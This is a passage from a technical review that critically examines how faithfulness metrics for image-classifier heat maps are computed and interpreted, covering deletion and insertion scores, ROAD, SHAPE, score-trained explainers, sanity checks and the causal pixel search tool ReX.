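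| Hottest first and coolest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, hottest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, coolest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD took 33 seconds to score one method, while ROAR took 3,903 seconds. This speed makes ROAD a practical default, although agreement between two versions of a test does not show that either is right. ROAD's filling also restores any region that can be predicted well from the surrounding pixels, such as clear sky or the snow in the husky example.

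Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a heat map's ROAR and ROAD scores can improve without the map containing more information about the network. They smoothed finished heat maps with two simple filters that had no access to the network or the image, so the smoothing could not add such information. The two filters still improved the ROAR score in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, and the ROAD score in 76 and 78.

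The argument has a gap because information and accuracy are different. Inverting a map's values preserves all its information but makes the ranking as wrong as possible. Conversely, smoothing might lose information but improve a noisy ranking. Their test on bird photographs is more telling. It compared two random controls, neither of which used any information about the network. After half of each image was deleted, retrained networks reached an accuracy of 0.71 when the deleted pixels were scattered and only 0.28 when they formed one rectangle.

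Retraining thus favours compact deletions, whereas scattered ones did more damage in the crop disease study, which did not retrain. In both cases, the random control needs to delete regions of the same shape as those the map selects. Song and colleagues' tests were inconclusive for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reports that two newer methods, F-Fidelity and GOAR, also try to keep out-of-distribution images from distorting the evaluation.

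### Subtracting deletion from insertion

Blücher and colleagues keep the original network and combine two scores instead. They tested 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet images, using five replacements, four region sizes and two networks. Deletion produced 17 different rankings of the explanation methods, and removing the pixels ranked least important first produced 23. In one comparison of three methods, integrated gradients came first on deletion when the removed pixels were replaced with patches from other photographs, and last when they were inpainted by a generative model. They point out that someone promoting a method could choose the set-up that favours it.

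The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the usual insertion score minus the deletion score, with the same replacement in both. Let $R$ be the area under the curve for a random pixel order, on a scale from 0 to 1. A map can beat the random order by at most $R$ on deletion and at most $1-R$ on insertion. A harsh replacement makes $R$ small, which leaves little room for maps to differ on deletion, but the two limits always add up to 1, so the maximum SRG is 1 for any replacement. SRG reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

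Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 methods and 10 replacements, and found that SRG was as unstable as the two scores it combines. They suspect that the earlier set-ups lacked replacements that remove much information. Subtracting one score from the other cannot solve the problem in general, as the linear model shows. Ranking feature 2 first gives an SRG of 0.25 when the replacement values are both 0, and −0.15 when they are 0 and 0.8. Ranking feature 1 first gives −0.25 and 0.15, so which ranking scores higher still depends on the replacement values.

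Blücher and colleagues also use $R$ to judge the replacements, and treat a high value as a sign that the network's outputs are reliable. Inpainting with a generative model did best by that measure. But $R$ is also high when a replacement leaves the evidence in place, and it would be highest if every pixel were replaced with itself.

### The breast MRI study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four replacements on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The transformer classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. "Black" and "white" were extreme values that no test scan contains, ten standard deviations below and above the average. The table gives deletion areas (lower is better) for some of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine a transformer's attention with gradients.

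| Method | Black | Lowest value in the scan | White | Masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement, but their results support a weaker claim. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM have the two lowest areas with all four replacements. Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first when the replacement is black, Grad-CAM ranks first when it is the lowest value or white, and the two tie when it is masked tokens, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap each time.

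The gap between the methods and a random order changes far more. When black replaces the removed pixels, the best method beats the random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With masked tokens, the best lead is 0.176, and HiResCAM is clearly better than random. The extreme black values probably disrupt the network so much that the order of removal hardly matters. Someone who tested only with black could have concluded that no map was informative.

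The researchers prefer masked tokens, partly because they separate the methods better. Wide separation is useful, but it does not prove that the methods are ranked correctly. The scores for GMAR, another attention method, are also inconsistent. Its area with masked tokens is 0.412 in one table and about 0.446 in another.

### Checking whether a ranking survives

Since no replacement is neutral, a comparison of heat maps needs several, chosen before anyone sees the scores.

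1. Pick replacements with different weaknesses, for instance the average colour, ROAD's filling and noise, plus masked tokens if the network is a transformer.
2. Run the network on an image that consists only of each replacement, and record the top class and the margin between P and Q. If the filling alone favours Q, deletion will shrink the margin whatever the map.
3. Score every map and its random control with every replacement.
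4. Note under which replacements the leader is still ahead by more than chance.

Averaging the areas over replacements can hide whether the order of the methods depends on the replacement, because a harsh replacement lowers every area and a reversal between two methods can cancel out. If the order changes, the reported result should include the condition, such as "better when grey replaces the pixels". In the MRI study, Grad-CAM had a lower deletion area than HiResCAM under all four replacements, but its advantage over Gradient Attention Rollout did not hold under all of them.

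## Whether a high score shows a faithful explanation

A heat map may not be faithful even if it beats its rivals on both deletion and insertion and keeps its lead when the replacement changes. In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) challenged the inference from high scores to faithfulness by making maps that score well although people cannot interpret them.

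### SHAPE

Their method, SHAPE (shifted adversaries using pixel elimination), hides random parts of an image, as RISE does, and records how far the probability of P falls. The heat of pixel $\lambda$ is the average fall over the masks that hide it:

$$N(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) - f(I \odot M)\,\big|\,M(\lambda) = 0\big]$$

RISE instead averages the probability itself, over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

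Many SHAPE maps look like splotches scattered over the image. For a photograph of a rooster, the researchers judged Grad-CAM's map to be the better explanation, but SHAPE's deletion area was 76.66% smaller and its insertion area almost 50% larger. The differences were smaller on average across randomly chosen ImageNet photographs.

| Network and test | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | RISE | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
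| ResNet-50, insertion | 0.684 | 0.712 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| ResNet-50, deletion | 0.223 | 0.209 | 0.091 | 0.104 |
| ResNet-101, insertion | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.788 | 0.844 |
| ResNet-101, deletion | 0.174 | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16, insertion | 0.614 | 0.642 | 0.755 | 0.731 |
| VGG-16, deletion | 0.118 | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.101 |

SHAPE beats Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ in all six rows. It beats RISE in only three, so the paper's conclusion that SHAPE outperforms existing explanations is too strong. One of those three wins is by 0.002, and the paper reports neither the number of test images nor any measure of variation. The table also doesn't include a random order for comparison.

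Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that deletion and insertion are not reliable on their own, and that people must assess the maps until someone devises a metric that matches human opinion. This conclusion follows only if SHAPE's maps are wrong about the network. But the researchers also argue that SHAPE is faithful to the network because it measures which regions the network needs. If so, its high scores are justified.

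The experiment therefore shows a gap between a map's score and its plausibility. The evidence for this gap is informal, because the researchers judged the maps themselves and did not test whether users could read them. They also criticise SHAPE because its heat often lies outside the object, but the network may be using the background. A metric that matched human opinion would penalise a map for showing this, which is the problem that deletion and insertion were meant to avoid.

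A stronger counterexample would be a map that scores well without depending on the network at all, as Fake-CAM does on average drop. SHAPE doesn't meet this standard for deletion and insertion, because it computes every value from the network's own outputs.

### SHAPE and RISE rank pixels alike

SHAPE is also much closer to RISE than the different descriptions suggest. Neither paper states the relation, but it follows from the two formulas. Let $S$ be RISE's score for a pixel, $q$ the chance that a mask keeps the pixel, and $F$ the mean probability of P over all masks. Write $H$ for the mean probability over the masks that hide the pixel. Every mask either keeps the pixel or hides it, so

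$$F = qS + (1-q)H$$

SHAPE's score is $f(I) - H$. Solving for $H$ and substituting gives

$$N = f(I) - \frac{F - qS}{1-q}$$

For a given image, $f(I)$, $F$ and $q$ are the same at every pixel, so $N$ is a linear function of $S$ with positive slope $q/(1-q)$. If both methods use the same masks, and enough of them, they rank the pixels in the same order and so get the same deletion and insertion scores. The relation also holds for masks with smooth edges, because both formulas weight each mask by how much of the pixel it keeps or hides.

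The table therefore compares RISE with itself under different settings. Petsiuk and colleagues kept each cell of the mask grid with probability 0.5. Chowdhury and colleagues used 6,000 masks on a grid of the same size but lowered the probability to 0.1, so an average mask shows about 5 of the 49 cells instead of about 25. They don't list separate settings for RISE.

This setting can reverse a ranking. Suppose a toy network gives "spoonbill" a probability of 0.9 when the body and neck are both visible. Otherwise, it gives 0.3 if the beak is visible and 0 if it is not.

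| Region | RISE, $q = 0.1$ | SHAPE, $q = 0.1$ | RISE, $q = 0.5$ | SHAPE, $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.306 | 0.891 | 0.450 | 0.675 |
| Body (same for neck) | 0.117 | 0.870 | 0.525 | 0.750 |

Both methods rank the beak first when $q = 0.1$ and last when $q = 0.5$. The order changes at $q = 1/3$.

The example also casts doubt on whether SHAPE measures necessity, as it is described as doing. In the complete image, hiding the beak doesn't change the probability, while hiding either the body or the neck lowers it to 0.3. SHAPE with $q = 0.1$ still ranks the beak first, because most of its masks hide the body or the neck anyway. Masks that hide 90% of the image mainly test which regions can produce the class when little else is visible, which is closer to sufficiency. A test of necessity needs masks that keep nearly all of the image.

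### Sampling and the undefined symbol

Random sampling may explain some of the splotches. SHAPE's published formula adds up the falls for a pixel and divides by the expected number of times the masks hide it, 5,400 out of 6,000. The actual number varies by chance, typically by about 23 if the masks have sharp edges. Suppose the average fall is 0.88. Two equally important pixels hidden 5,423 and 5,377 times then get scores of 0.884 and 0.876.

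That gap of about 0.008 is larger than many real differences. If keeping a pixel triples the average probability from 0.02 to 0.06, RISE's score rises by 0.04, but SHAPE's rises by only a ninth of that, or 0.004. RISE has a similar sampling error, but its formula multiplies the error by the masked image's probability, which is usually small when so little is visible. Dividing by the actual count would remove this error from SHAPE. The error presumably does not hide the real differences completely, since SHAPE's maps score well on average.

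The minus sign in the formula above is also uncertain, because the paper prints "~" there without defining it, and that symbol can mean an absolute difference. The two versions give the same result as long as no masked image gets a higher probability than the complete one, which is likely for a confident prediction when 90% of the image is hidden.

The signed and absolute versions can differ for a class that starts with a low probability. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, hiding the cat may raise the probability of "bullmastiff". The signed version then lowers the scores of the cat's pixels, while the absolute version raises them because it takes the change as evidence that those pixels matter. In that case, the relation with RISE fails. Chowdhury and colleagues show a map for a class with a probability of 9.41%, so low starting probabilities do occur in practice.

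### Judging masks by masking

The deletion and insertion metrics hide parts of the image, as RISE and SHAPE do, so using them to score RISE and SHAPE is partly circular. The method and the metric can share an error, which then goes unnoticed.

Petsiuk and colleagues give an example of such an error, although they raise it for a different reason. If pixels inserted on a plain canvas happen to form an oval, the network may classify the image as "balloon". When RISE makes a map for that class, masks that leave an oval visible on black will get a high probability, so RISE will mark the oval's pixels as important. Inserting those pixels on a black canvas then raises the probability of "balloon", and the map scores well, even though the network may not detect a balloon in the complete photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image partly to make such accidents less likely.

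A high score for RISE shows that its map predicts how the network responds when pixels are removed in a particular way. Grad-CAM computes its map from the complete image, so its score reflects how well gradients predict the effect of large edits. Researchers can reduce the overlap between how a map is made and how it is scored by using a different kind of edit for each, such as black masks to make the map and ROAD's filling to score it.

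### Maps trained on the score

Two methods from 2026 make maps by optimizing the scores used to judge them. They train a second network, the explainer, to produce maps with good deletion and insertion areas for a fixed classifier. This training is difficult because the scores depend on sorting pixels by heat. A tiny change in heat usually leaves the order, and hence the score, unchanged, so there is no useful gradient.

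In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) solve this by choosing a random number $k$ at each training step, keeping the $k$ hottest pixels and rewarding the explainer when the classifier still gives P a high probability. They add noise to the heat values and use a smooth approximation of the selection to obtain gradients. Averaged over random values of $k$, the reward approximates the insertion area. They trained this explainer, called Ra-NEM, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others with four classifiers. The table gives insertion minus deletion for some of the methods.

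| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.294 | 0.008 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 | 0.013 |
| RISE | 0.422 | 12.835 |
| IBA (convolutional networks only) | 0.455 | 0.240 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.004 |

Ra-NEM came first on three of the four classifiers but fifth on VGG-16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest this happens because Ra-NEM predicts a map for an image without checking it against the classifier's output for that image.

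Another of their tables overstates Ra-NEM's lead. It compares Ra-NEM's 0.607 on ResNet-50 with 0.294 for the plain gradient and 0.374 for integrated gradients, but the last two figures are identical to those methods' averages over all four classifiers.

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) replace the sorting with a smooth approximation and train their explainer, AHA, directly to lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area. AHA can also refine a map with a few extra training steps on the test image. They score AHA on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, averaging over black, grey and blurred replacements. These are the results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

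| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Difference | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.2858 | 0.4982 | 0.2124 | 0.014 |
| MDA | 0.1556 | 0.6112 | 0.4556 | 13.645 |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 0.4961 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 0.4731 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 0.5271 | 0.547 |

MDA also optimises the metrics, but from scratch for each image. TIS removes sets of patches from the transformer and does not train on the score, yet it beats unrefined AHA on insertion and on the difference. On a second transformer, ViT-B/32, TIS narrowly beats even refined AHA on insertion, 0.6094 to 0.6080.

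Møller and colleagues defend optimising these curves by pointing out that researchers widely accept them as measures of faithfulness. They argue that anyone who accepts them should want the best possible curve, and that optimising it is more principled than relying on a heuristic. The argument is consistent, and the paper's title makes clear that it depends on accepting the curves as measures of faithfulness. But once a method has been trained on the score, a high score mostly shows that the training worked, so evidence that the map is faithful has to come from elsewhere.

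Their check on the choice of replacement illustrates the problem. They rescored three methods on one classifier with noise, zeros and blur. Ra-NEM led each time, scoring 0.429 with noise, 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blur, against RISE's 0.266, 0.267 and 0.198. However, Ra-NEM had been trained on all three kinds of replacement, so a kind not used in its training, such as inpainting, would have been a better test.

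The strongest reason to distinguish a high score from a faithful explanation comes from Schinagl and colleagues' own design. They warn that an explainer trained on single pixels could exploit fine patterns that trigger weaknesses in the classifier. To prevent this, they rank larger regions during training, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated hot spots. The metric includes none of these safeguards, so a map that exploited such weaknesses could still achieve a good area under the curve. Preventing such maps makes sense only if faithfulness requires more than a good score. Schinagl and colleagues accept that the metrics "remain proxy measures of explanation quality".

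AHA's explainer processes the image with DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network that is separate from the classifier under study. A crisp edge around an animal may therefore reflect what DINOv3 has learned about objects, even if the classifier responds to something less precise. The researchers report that a segmentation benchmark supports AHA, but agreement with an object's outline is evidence that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful.

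A single ranking may also be unable to describe the network. Møller and colleagues prove that the order with the best area contains the best set of pixels at every size, provided that each best set lies inside the next larger one. They concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many models. The toy spoonbill network does not meet this condition, because its best single region is the beak, with a probability of 0.3, but its best pair is the body and neck, with 0.9. No order can start with the beak and also have the body and neck as its first two regions. Showing the body and neck first gives the best insertion area, but it puts the most informative single region last.

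### What a ranking leaves out

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on how the pixels rank by heat. Gomez and colleagues showed this by multiplying all the values in a heat map of a bird by a constant and applying a softmax, which preserves the order but concentrates the heat. As they increased the constant, a broad glow shrank to a small spot, but both scores stayed the same. The scores therefore cannot support a claim that the beak mattered three times as much as the body, even if the colours suggest it.

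Gomez and colleagues call a map calibrated if the heat of each region is proportional to the region's effect on the class score. To test this, they remove regions from hottest to coolest and correlate each region's heat with the resulting change in the score. They do the same while inserting regions. They tested some methods this way on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species.

| Method | Deletion area | Correlation in deletion | Correlation in insertion |
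|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.57 | −0.11 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 0.32 | −0.05 |

RISE has the best deletion correlation but one of the worst areas under the deletion curve, so a method can assign heat in proportion to each region's effect on the class score and still rank the regions poorly. The insertion correlations are close to zero, which Gomez and colleagues take as a sign that nobody has designed these methods to be calibrated.

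Part of the pattern may come from the procedure. Deletion always removes the hottest regions first, and a network often loses confidence early in deletion whichever regions are removed. High heat then coincides with large falls in confidence even if the map is uninformative. In insertion, confidence tends to return late, when only cool regions are left to add, which pushes the correlation below zero. Running the test on random maps would show how much of each value is due to the procedure.

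### When metrics disagree

Reporting more metrics helps only if they measure the same thing. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this with methods from psychology, where researchers have long had to judge tests without knowing the true value of what they measure. They distinguish validity (measuring the intended property) from reliability (giving consistent results). A metric must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough. For example, a metric that ranked explanation methods alphabetically would give consistent results without measuring faithfulness.

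They trained a network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and compared four explanation methods with an edge detector that knows nothing about the network. They asked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same way from image to image, and measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the same ranking for every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than expected by chance. The researchers also correlated the scores that different metrics gave to the same maps.

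Researchers have found that some metrics could be unreliable for individual maps, that details of the calculation changed the results, and that the metrics did not capture one common notion of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a later review, notes that the method one metric ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another, and recommends reporting several metrics together with their disagreements. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Loercher (2024) draws on psychological testing to propose a way to check whether new metrics are reliable.

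A metric can have a low alpha without being faulty, because Grad-CAM could be more faithful on some photographs and RISE on others. A low alpha still limits what readers can conclude from an average. Ra-NEM's lead over each of the other methods is statistically significant across 1,000 images, but the average does not show how often Ra-NEM outscores them, which someone with a single photograph needs to know.

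Some disagreements between metrics have an identifiable cause. One metric that Tomsett and colleagues tested changes a single pixel at a time, restores it, and correlates the changes in output with the heat assigned to each pixel. Deletion removes pixels cumulatively. In the photograph of two spoonbills where either bird is enough, removing one bird or a patch of background does not change the output. Changing any single pixel therefore has no effect, so the correlation is undefined, whereas deletion correctly gives the better score to the map that marks both birds. Someone who knows how each metric handles such redundancy can learn from the disagreement, which averaging the two scores would hide.

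### Tests with known answers

Even if all the metrics agreed, a map might not show what the network uses. *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2024) evaluated heat maps across several methods and metrics because earlier work had found such maps limited and inconsistent. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) cites that study for the danger that maps may fail to reveal a shortcut even when the network uses it consistently. A well-known shortcut is the watermark on about 20% of the horse photographs in the PASCAL VOC training images. If every map in a comparison misses the watermark, one of them will still have the best deletion score.

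Researchers can avoid this by building the shortcut themselves. They could add a watermark to the training photographs of one class, train a network, and confirm that adding or erasing the watermark changes the network's prediction. A faithful map for a watermarked image should then rank the watermark among the most important regions. This test requires no deletion curve, and the researchers know what the map should highlight before they see it.

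*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used a similar design, with captions written on photographs. The researchers varied how often the captions were wrong and found that their networks relied much more on the picture than on the caption. They showed heat maps to 50 online workers and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. The workers were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This result depends on both the maps and the readers, since a person can misread a faithful map. Comparing the total heat on the caption with the total on the picture would test the maps alone.

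A network trained on an artificial task with planted features may not resemble the one a user cares about. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create images with known true maps, but they had to use very simple models, and the results did not predict what they found with more complex ones. Planting a watermark in ordinary photographs is a better compromise, although it tests only whether a map can find a conspicuous, compact cue.

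Parameter randomisation takes less computation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a heat map changes when the network changes. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels, so it cannot learn what the classes look like. A map that stays the same in either case cannot explain what the original network learned. Some established methods failed, and Adebayo and colleagues compare their output to edge detection, which also produces convincing outlines without a trained network. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods passed completely. For an image of a handwritten zero, most methods gave similar maps for a properly trained network and for one trained on random labels, which performed no better than chance.

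Passing the check is a minimum requirement. RISE and SHAPE should pass easily because they depend only on the network's outputs, so the check cannot show whether SHAPE's splotches are faithful.

Randomising the classifier's weights is an even less informative test for a trained explainer. Møller and colleagues did this and found almost no correlation (0.051) between Ra-NEM's maps before and after. They conclude that Ra-NEM has not simply learned to outline objects. But Ra-NEM reads the classifier's internal activations, and randomising the weights scrambles them, so an explainer that only outlined objects would also produce nonsense. A harder test would be to train a new explainer for a classifier that had learned from shuffled labels. If the new explainer's maps still neatly outlined objects, the outlines would not be evidence of what a properly trained classifier uses.

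## Testing the causal claim by searching for decisive pixels

Randomising the weights or planting a watermark can expose a bad heat map, but neither test produces a claim about a particular photograph that a user could check. Another approach starts with such a claim, for example that certain pixels are enough for the network to assign the label, and searches for pixels that make it true. Running the network on the edited photograph then shows whether the claim holds for that edit.

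### Actual causality and responsibility

ReX, the tool that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) present in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, takes its definitions from the theory of actual causality, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to say when one particular event caused another. In Halpern's later version, a set of variables $X$ with values $x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

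1. The variables had those values and the outcome occurred.
2. With other values for $X$, the outcome would not have occurred, if some further variables $W$ (possibly none) keep the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets condition 2.

The role of $W$ is clearest when there is a backup cause. Suppose two children throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it. Removing the first throw alone would not save the bottle, because the second stone would then break it. But if we also hold fixed the fact that the second stone never touched the bottle, the bottle survives, so the first throw was a cause.

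Responsibility measures a cause's share in an outcome. It equals $1/(|X|+|W|)$ for the smallest sets $X$ and $W$ that satisfy the definition of a cause. If 11 people vote unanimously, six of them would have to switch to change the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a vote of six to five, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1.

For a classifier, the variables are the output and the pixels, each of which is either visible or masked. Masking one pixel doesn't change the others, so Chockler and colleagues treat the pixels as causally independent, and $W$ can be empty. A set of necessary pixels is then an actual cause of the photograph's label.

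ReX, however, looks for sufficient pixels. Chockler and colleagues start from a fully masked image, which the network does not label P, and prove that the masking of the sufficient pixels is an actual cause of the missing label. Both kinds of set can therefore be called causal, but only the necessary pixels are an actual cause of the label on the original photograph.

A pixel's responsibility in ReX is one divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it, or zero if no such set exists. Computing this exactly is infeasible for real images. Even checking that a given set is minimal can require testing a huge number of its subsets, and the paper proves that this check is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

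### How ReX searches

ReX needs only the network's inputs and outputs. It approximates the definition as follows.

1. Split the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the network on every combination of visible rectangles, with the rest masked. There are 15 combinations, including the complete image.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility. It gets 1 if it produces P alone, and 1/2 if it needs one other rectangle.
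4. Split the rectangles of a successful combination again. If two are needed together, keep one intact while splitting the other, then swap them.
5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility. Spread each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels.
6. Repeat from 20 random starting splits and combine the results into one map.
7. Starting from a fully masked image, restore pixels in order of responsibility until the network returns P.

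The last step guarantees that the set is sufficient, because the network has just returned P for exactly those pixels, but the set may not be minimal, because ReX never removes unnecessary pixels from it. By default, ReX follows only the smallest successful combination in each round, so it can miss other sets of pixels that also produce the label. The search also assumes that the most important pixels lie in the most important rectangles.

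Step 3 follows the paper's definition and worked case, but the paper's algorithm instead counts how many other rectangles must be masked before masking a given one changes the label. If two rectangles are each enough alone, the algorithm gives each of them 1/2 instead of 1.

The number of runs grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels. Splitting an image 224 pixels wide into rectangles of under 10 pixels takes about seven rounds, so 20 starts need roughly 2,000 runs if one rectangle is enough in every round. Chockler and colleagues report about 6 seconds per image for ReX, including step 7. Grad-CAM computes its map almost instantly but takes about 4 seconds when the same step is included.

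### Smaller sets, mixed scores

Chockler and colleagues compared methods by applying step 7 to each one's ranking and recording how much of the image the network needed. They also computed insertion and deletion, dividing each curve by the network's confidence on the complete image, so the area under an insertion curve can exceed 1. These are some of the ImageNet results for ResNet50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

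| Method | ResNet50: image needed | ResNet50: insertion | ResNet50: deletion | ViT: image needed | ViT: insertion | ViT: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 | 16.9% | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.41 | 62.8% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 | 22.5% | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 0.37 | 33.6% | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 0.53 | 0.18 | 47.1% | 0.48 | 0.15 |

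ReX found the smallest sets in all 12 comparisons, across three networks and four image collections. On the third network, ConvNeXt, it needed 2.9% of an ImageNet photograph. The size test suits ReX, though, because ReX builds its ranking by masking and looking for small successful sets, and step 7 does the same.

The paper's claim that ReX outperforms the other tools on insertion holds only for ResNet50. LIME had the better insertion score in all four comparisons on the vision transformer and in one on ConvNeXt. ReX never had the best deletion score.

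Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion is a poor measure. In a photograph of a starfish, ReX found four separate sufficient sets. Its map had an insertion area of 0.97 but a deletion area of 0.32, because the label doesn't change until deletion has damaged all four sets. This redundancy explains why some photographs have high deletion areas, but not why LIME beats ReX on the same photographs, since it affects both methods.

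One collection comes closer to having a known answer. The researchers pasted black patches onto ImageNet photographs in places where the patches did not change the label, so a good set should mostly avoid them. With ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX set lay outside the patch, against 89% for LIME and 85% for Grad-CAM. But if the masking value is also black, restoring a pixel of the patch changes nothing, which by itself accounts for some of a masking-based method's result.

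### Sufficient, contrastive and complete sets

Kelly and Chockler use ReX's ranking to find two more kinds of pixel set. A *contrastive* set produces P when kept alone, and removing it from the photograph changes the class. A *complete* set produces P with the same confidence as the whole photograph. Adjustment pixels are those added to a contrastive set to make it complete.

To find a contrastive set, the algorithm runs insertion and deletion at the same time. It moves pixels in order of responsibility from the photograph to a masked canvas, and stops when the classifier labels the canvas P and no longer labels the photograph P. The user can also require the canvas to reach a fraction δ of the original confidence. The algorithm then adds pixels from the bottom of the ranking until the confidence matches the original to four decimal places.

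Kelly and Chockler introduce contrastive explanations with the question "why did this happen, and not that?", but the user never chooses the alternative to be explained. The alternative is whatever class the network returns after the contrastive set is removed, which was "leaf beetle" for a ladybug and "toilet seat" for a washbasin. A later version of the paper calls the same kind of set δ-complete, a less misleading name.

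For a chosen Q, the search could instead look for the smallest set of pixels whose removal puts Q's logit above P's. Such a set may not exist. Masking a spoonbill's neck removes evidence for "spoonbill" without supplying the S-shaped neck of a flamingo, and a third class may become the top prediction. Lipton's and Miller's difference conditions also require the counterpart in Q, which masking cannot show.

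Kelly and Chockler measured how far the classes returned after removal lie from P in the tree of ImageNet classes. Most are fairly close, given a maximum possible distance of 24. Removing the highlighted pixels around a colobus monkey's muzzle changed ResNet50's output to "guenon", another monkey. At the other extreme, MobileNet misclassified a photograph as an ox and returned "moped" after the removal.

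The experiments covered three networks and three collections, including about 4,000 ImageNet photographs. With δ set to 1, they found these patterns:

| Network | Sufficient set | Contrastive set | Adjustment pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Smallest | Smallest | Very few |
| Swin-T (a transformer) | Small | Slightly larger than MobileNet's | Similar to MobileNet's on ImageNet |
| MobileNet | Much larger than the other two | Larger than ResNet50's | Fewest across the three collections |

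Lowering δ to 0.5 made the contrastive sets smaller and generally left more pixels for the adjustment.

A complete set can cover most of the picture. For the washbasin, the contrastive set had a confidence of 0.757, above the 0.6 of the whole photograph, and the complete set had to include 82% of the image to bring the confidence back down to 0.6. Matching the whole photograph's confidence is also weak evidence that a set is complete, because the confidence can fall to 0.6 even when adding the remaining pixels would still move it up and down.

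### When either of two patches is enough

Redundant evidence shows how the approaches differ. Take an image with four regions, two of which, A and B, contain the pattern that a network associates with P. The pattern has strength $a = 1$ in A and $b = 0.9$ in B, and the network has only two classes, with a margin of

$$m = 4\max(a,b) - 2$$

The margin is 2 for the complete image. Masking only A lowers it to 1.6, masking only B leaves it at 2, and masking both lowers it to −2. The network therefore returns P if either patch is visible, as with the two spoonbills.

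The gradient depends only on the stronger patch, A, which has a slope of 4. B has a slope of 0, so a plain gradient map shows it the same way as the empty background. If the network instead added the two strengths and levelled off at 1, both slopes would be zero and the map would be blank.

The deletion curve for the first map starts with the removal of A, which leaves three tied regions. The probability of P falls from 0.88 to 0.83 when A is removed, and to 0.12 once B is removed too. The area under the curve is 0.39 if the sorting routine happens to remove B next, and 0.75 if it removes B last. The curve records a late fall, but the area alone does not show that two patches could each support the label.

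An exhaustive search over the four regions gives a fuller answer:

- {A} and {B} are each sufficient.
- Neither is necessary alone.
- {A, B} is the smallest necessary set, and also the smallest contrastive one.

In the terms of actual causality, the two patches together caused the label, and each has a responsibility of 1/2.

An ordinary ReX search would return only one of the patches, A or B, probably depending on the random splits. A user might then conclude that the network ignores the other. ReX's manual gives a real example in *Contrastive Explanations*, a photograph of a tandem bicycle. Removing the first sufficient set of pixels did not change the label "tandem". A wider search found three sets that were each sufficient, and a combination of them was both sufficient and necessary. According to the manual, this search can take a lot of computation, and it can fail if the photograph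 contains more sufficient sets than the search has found.

### What the search gains and costs

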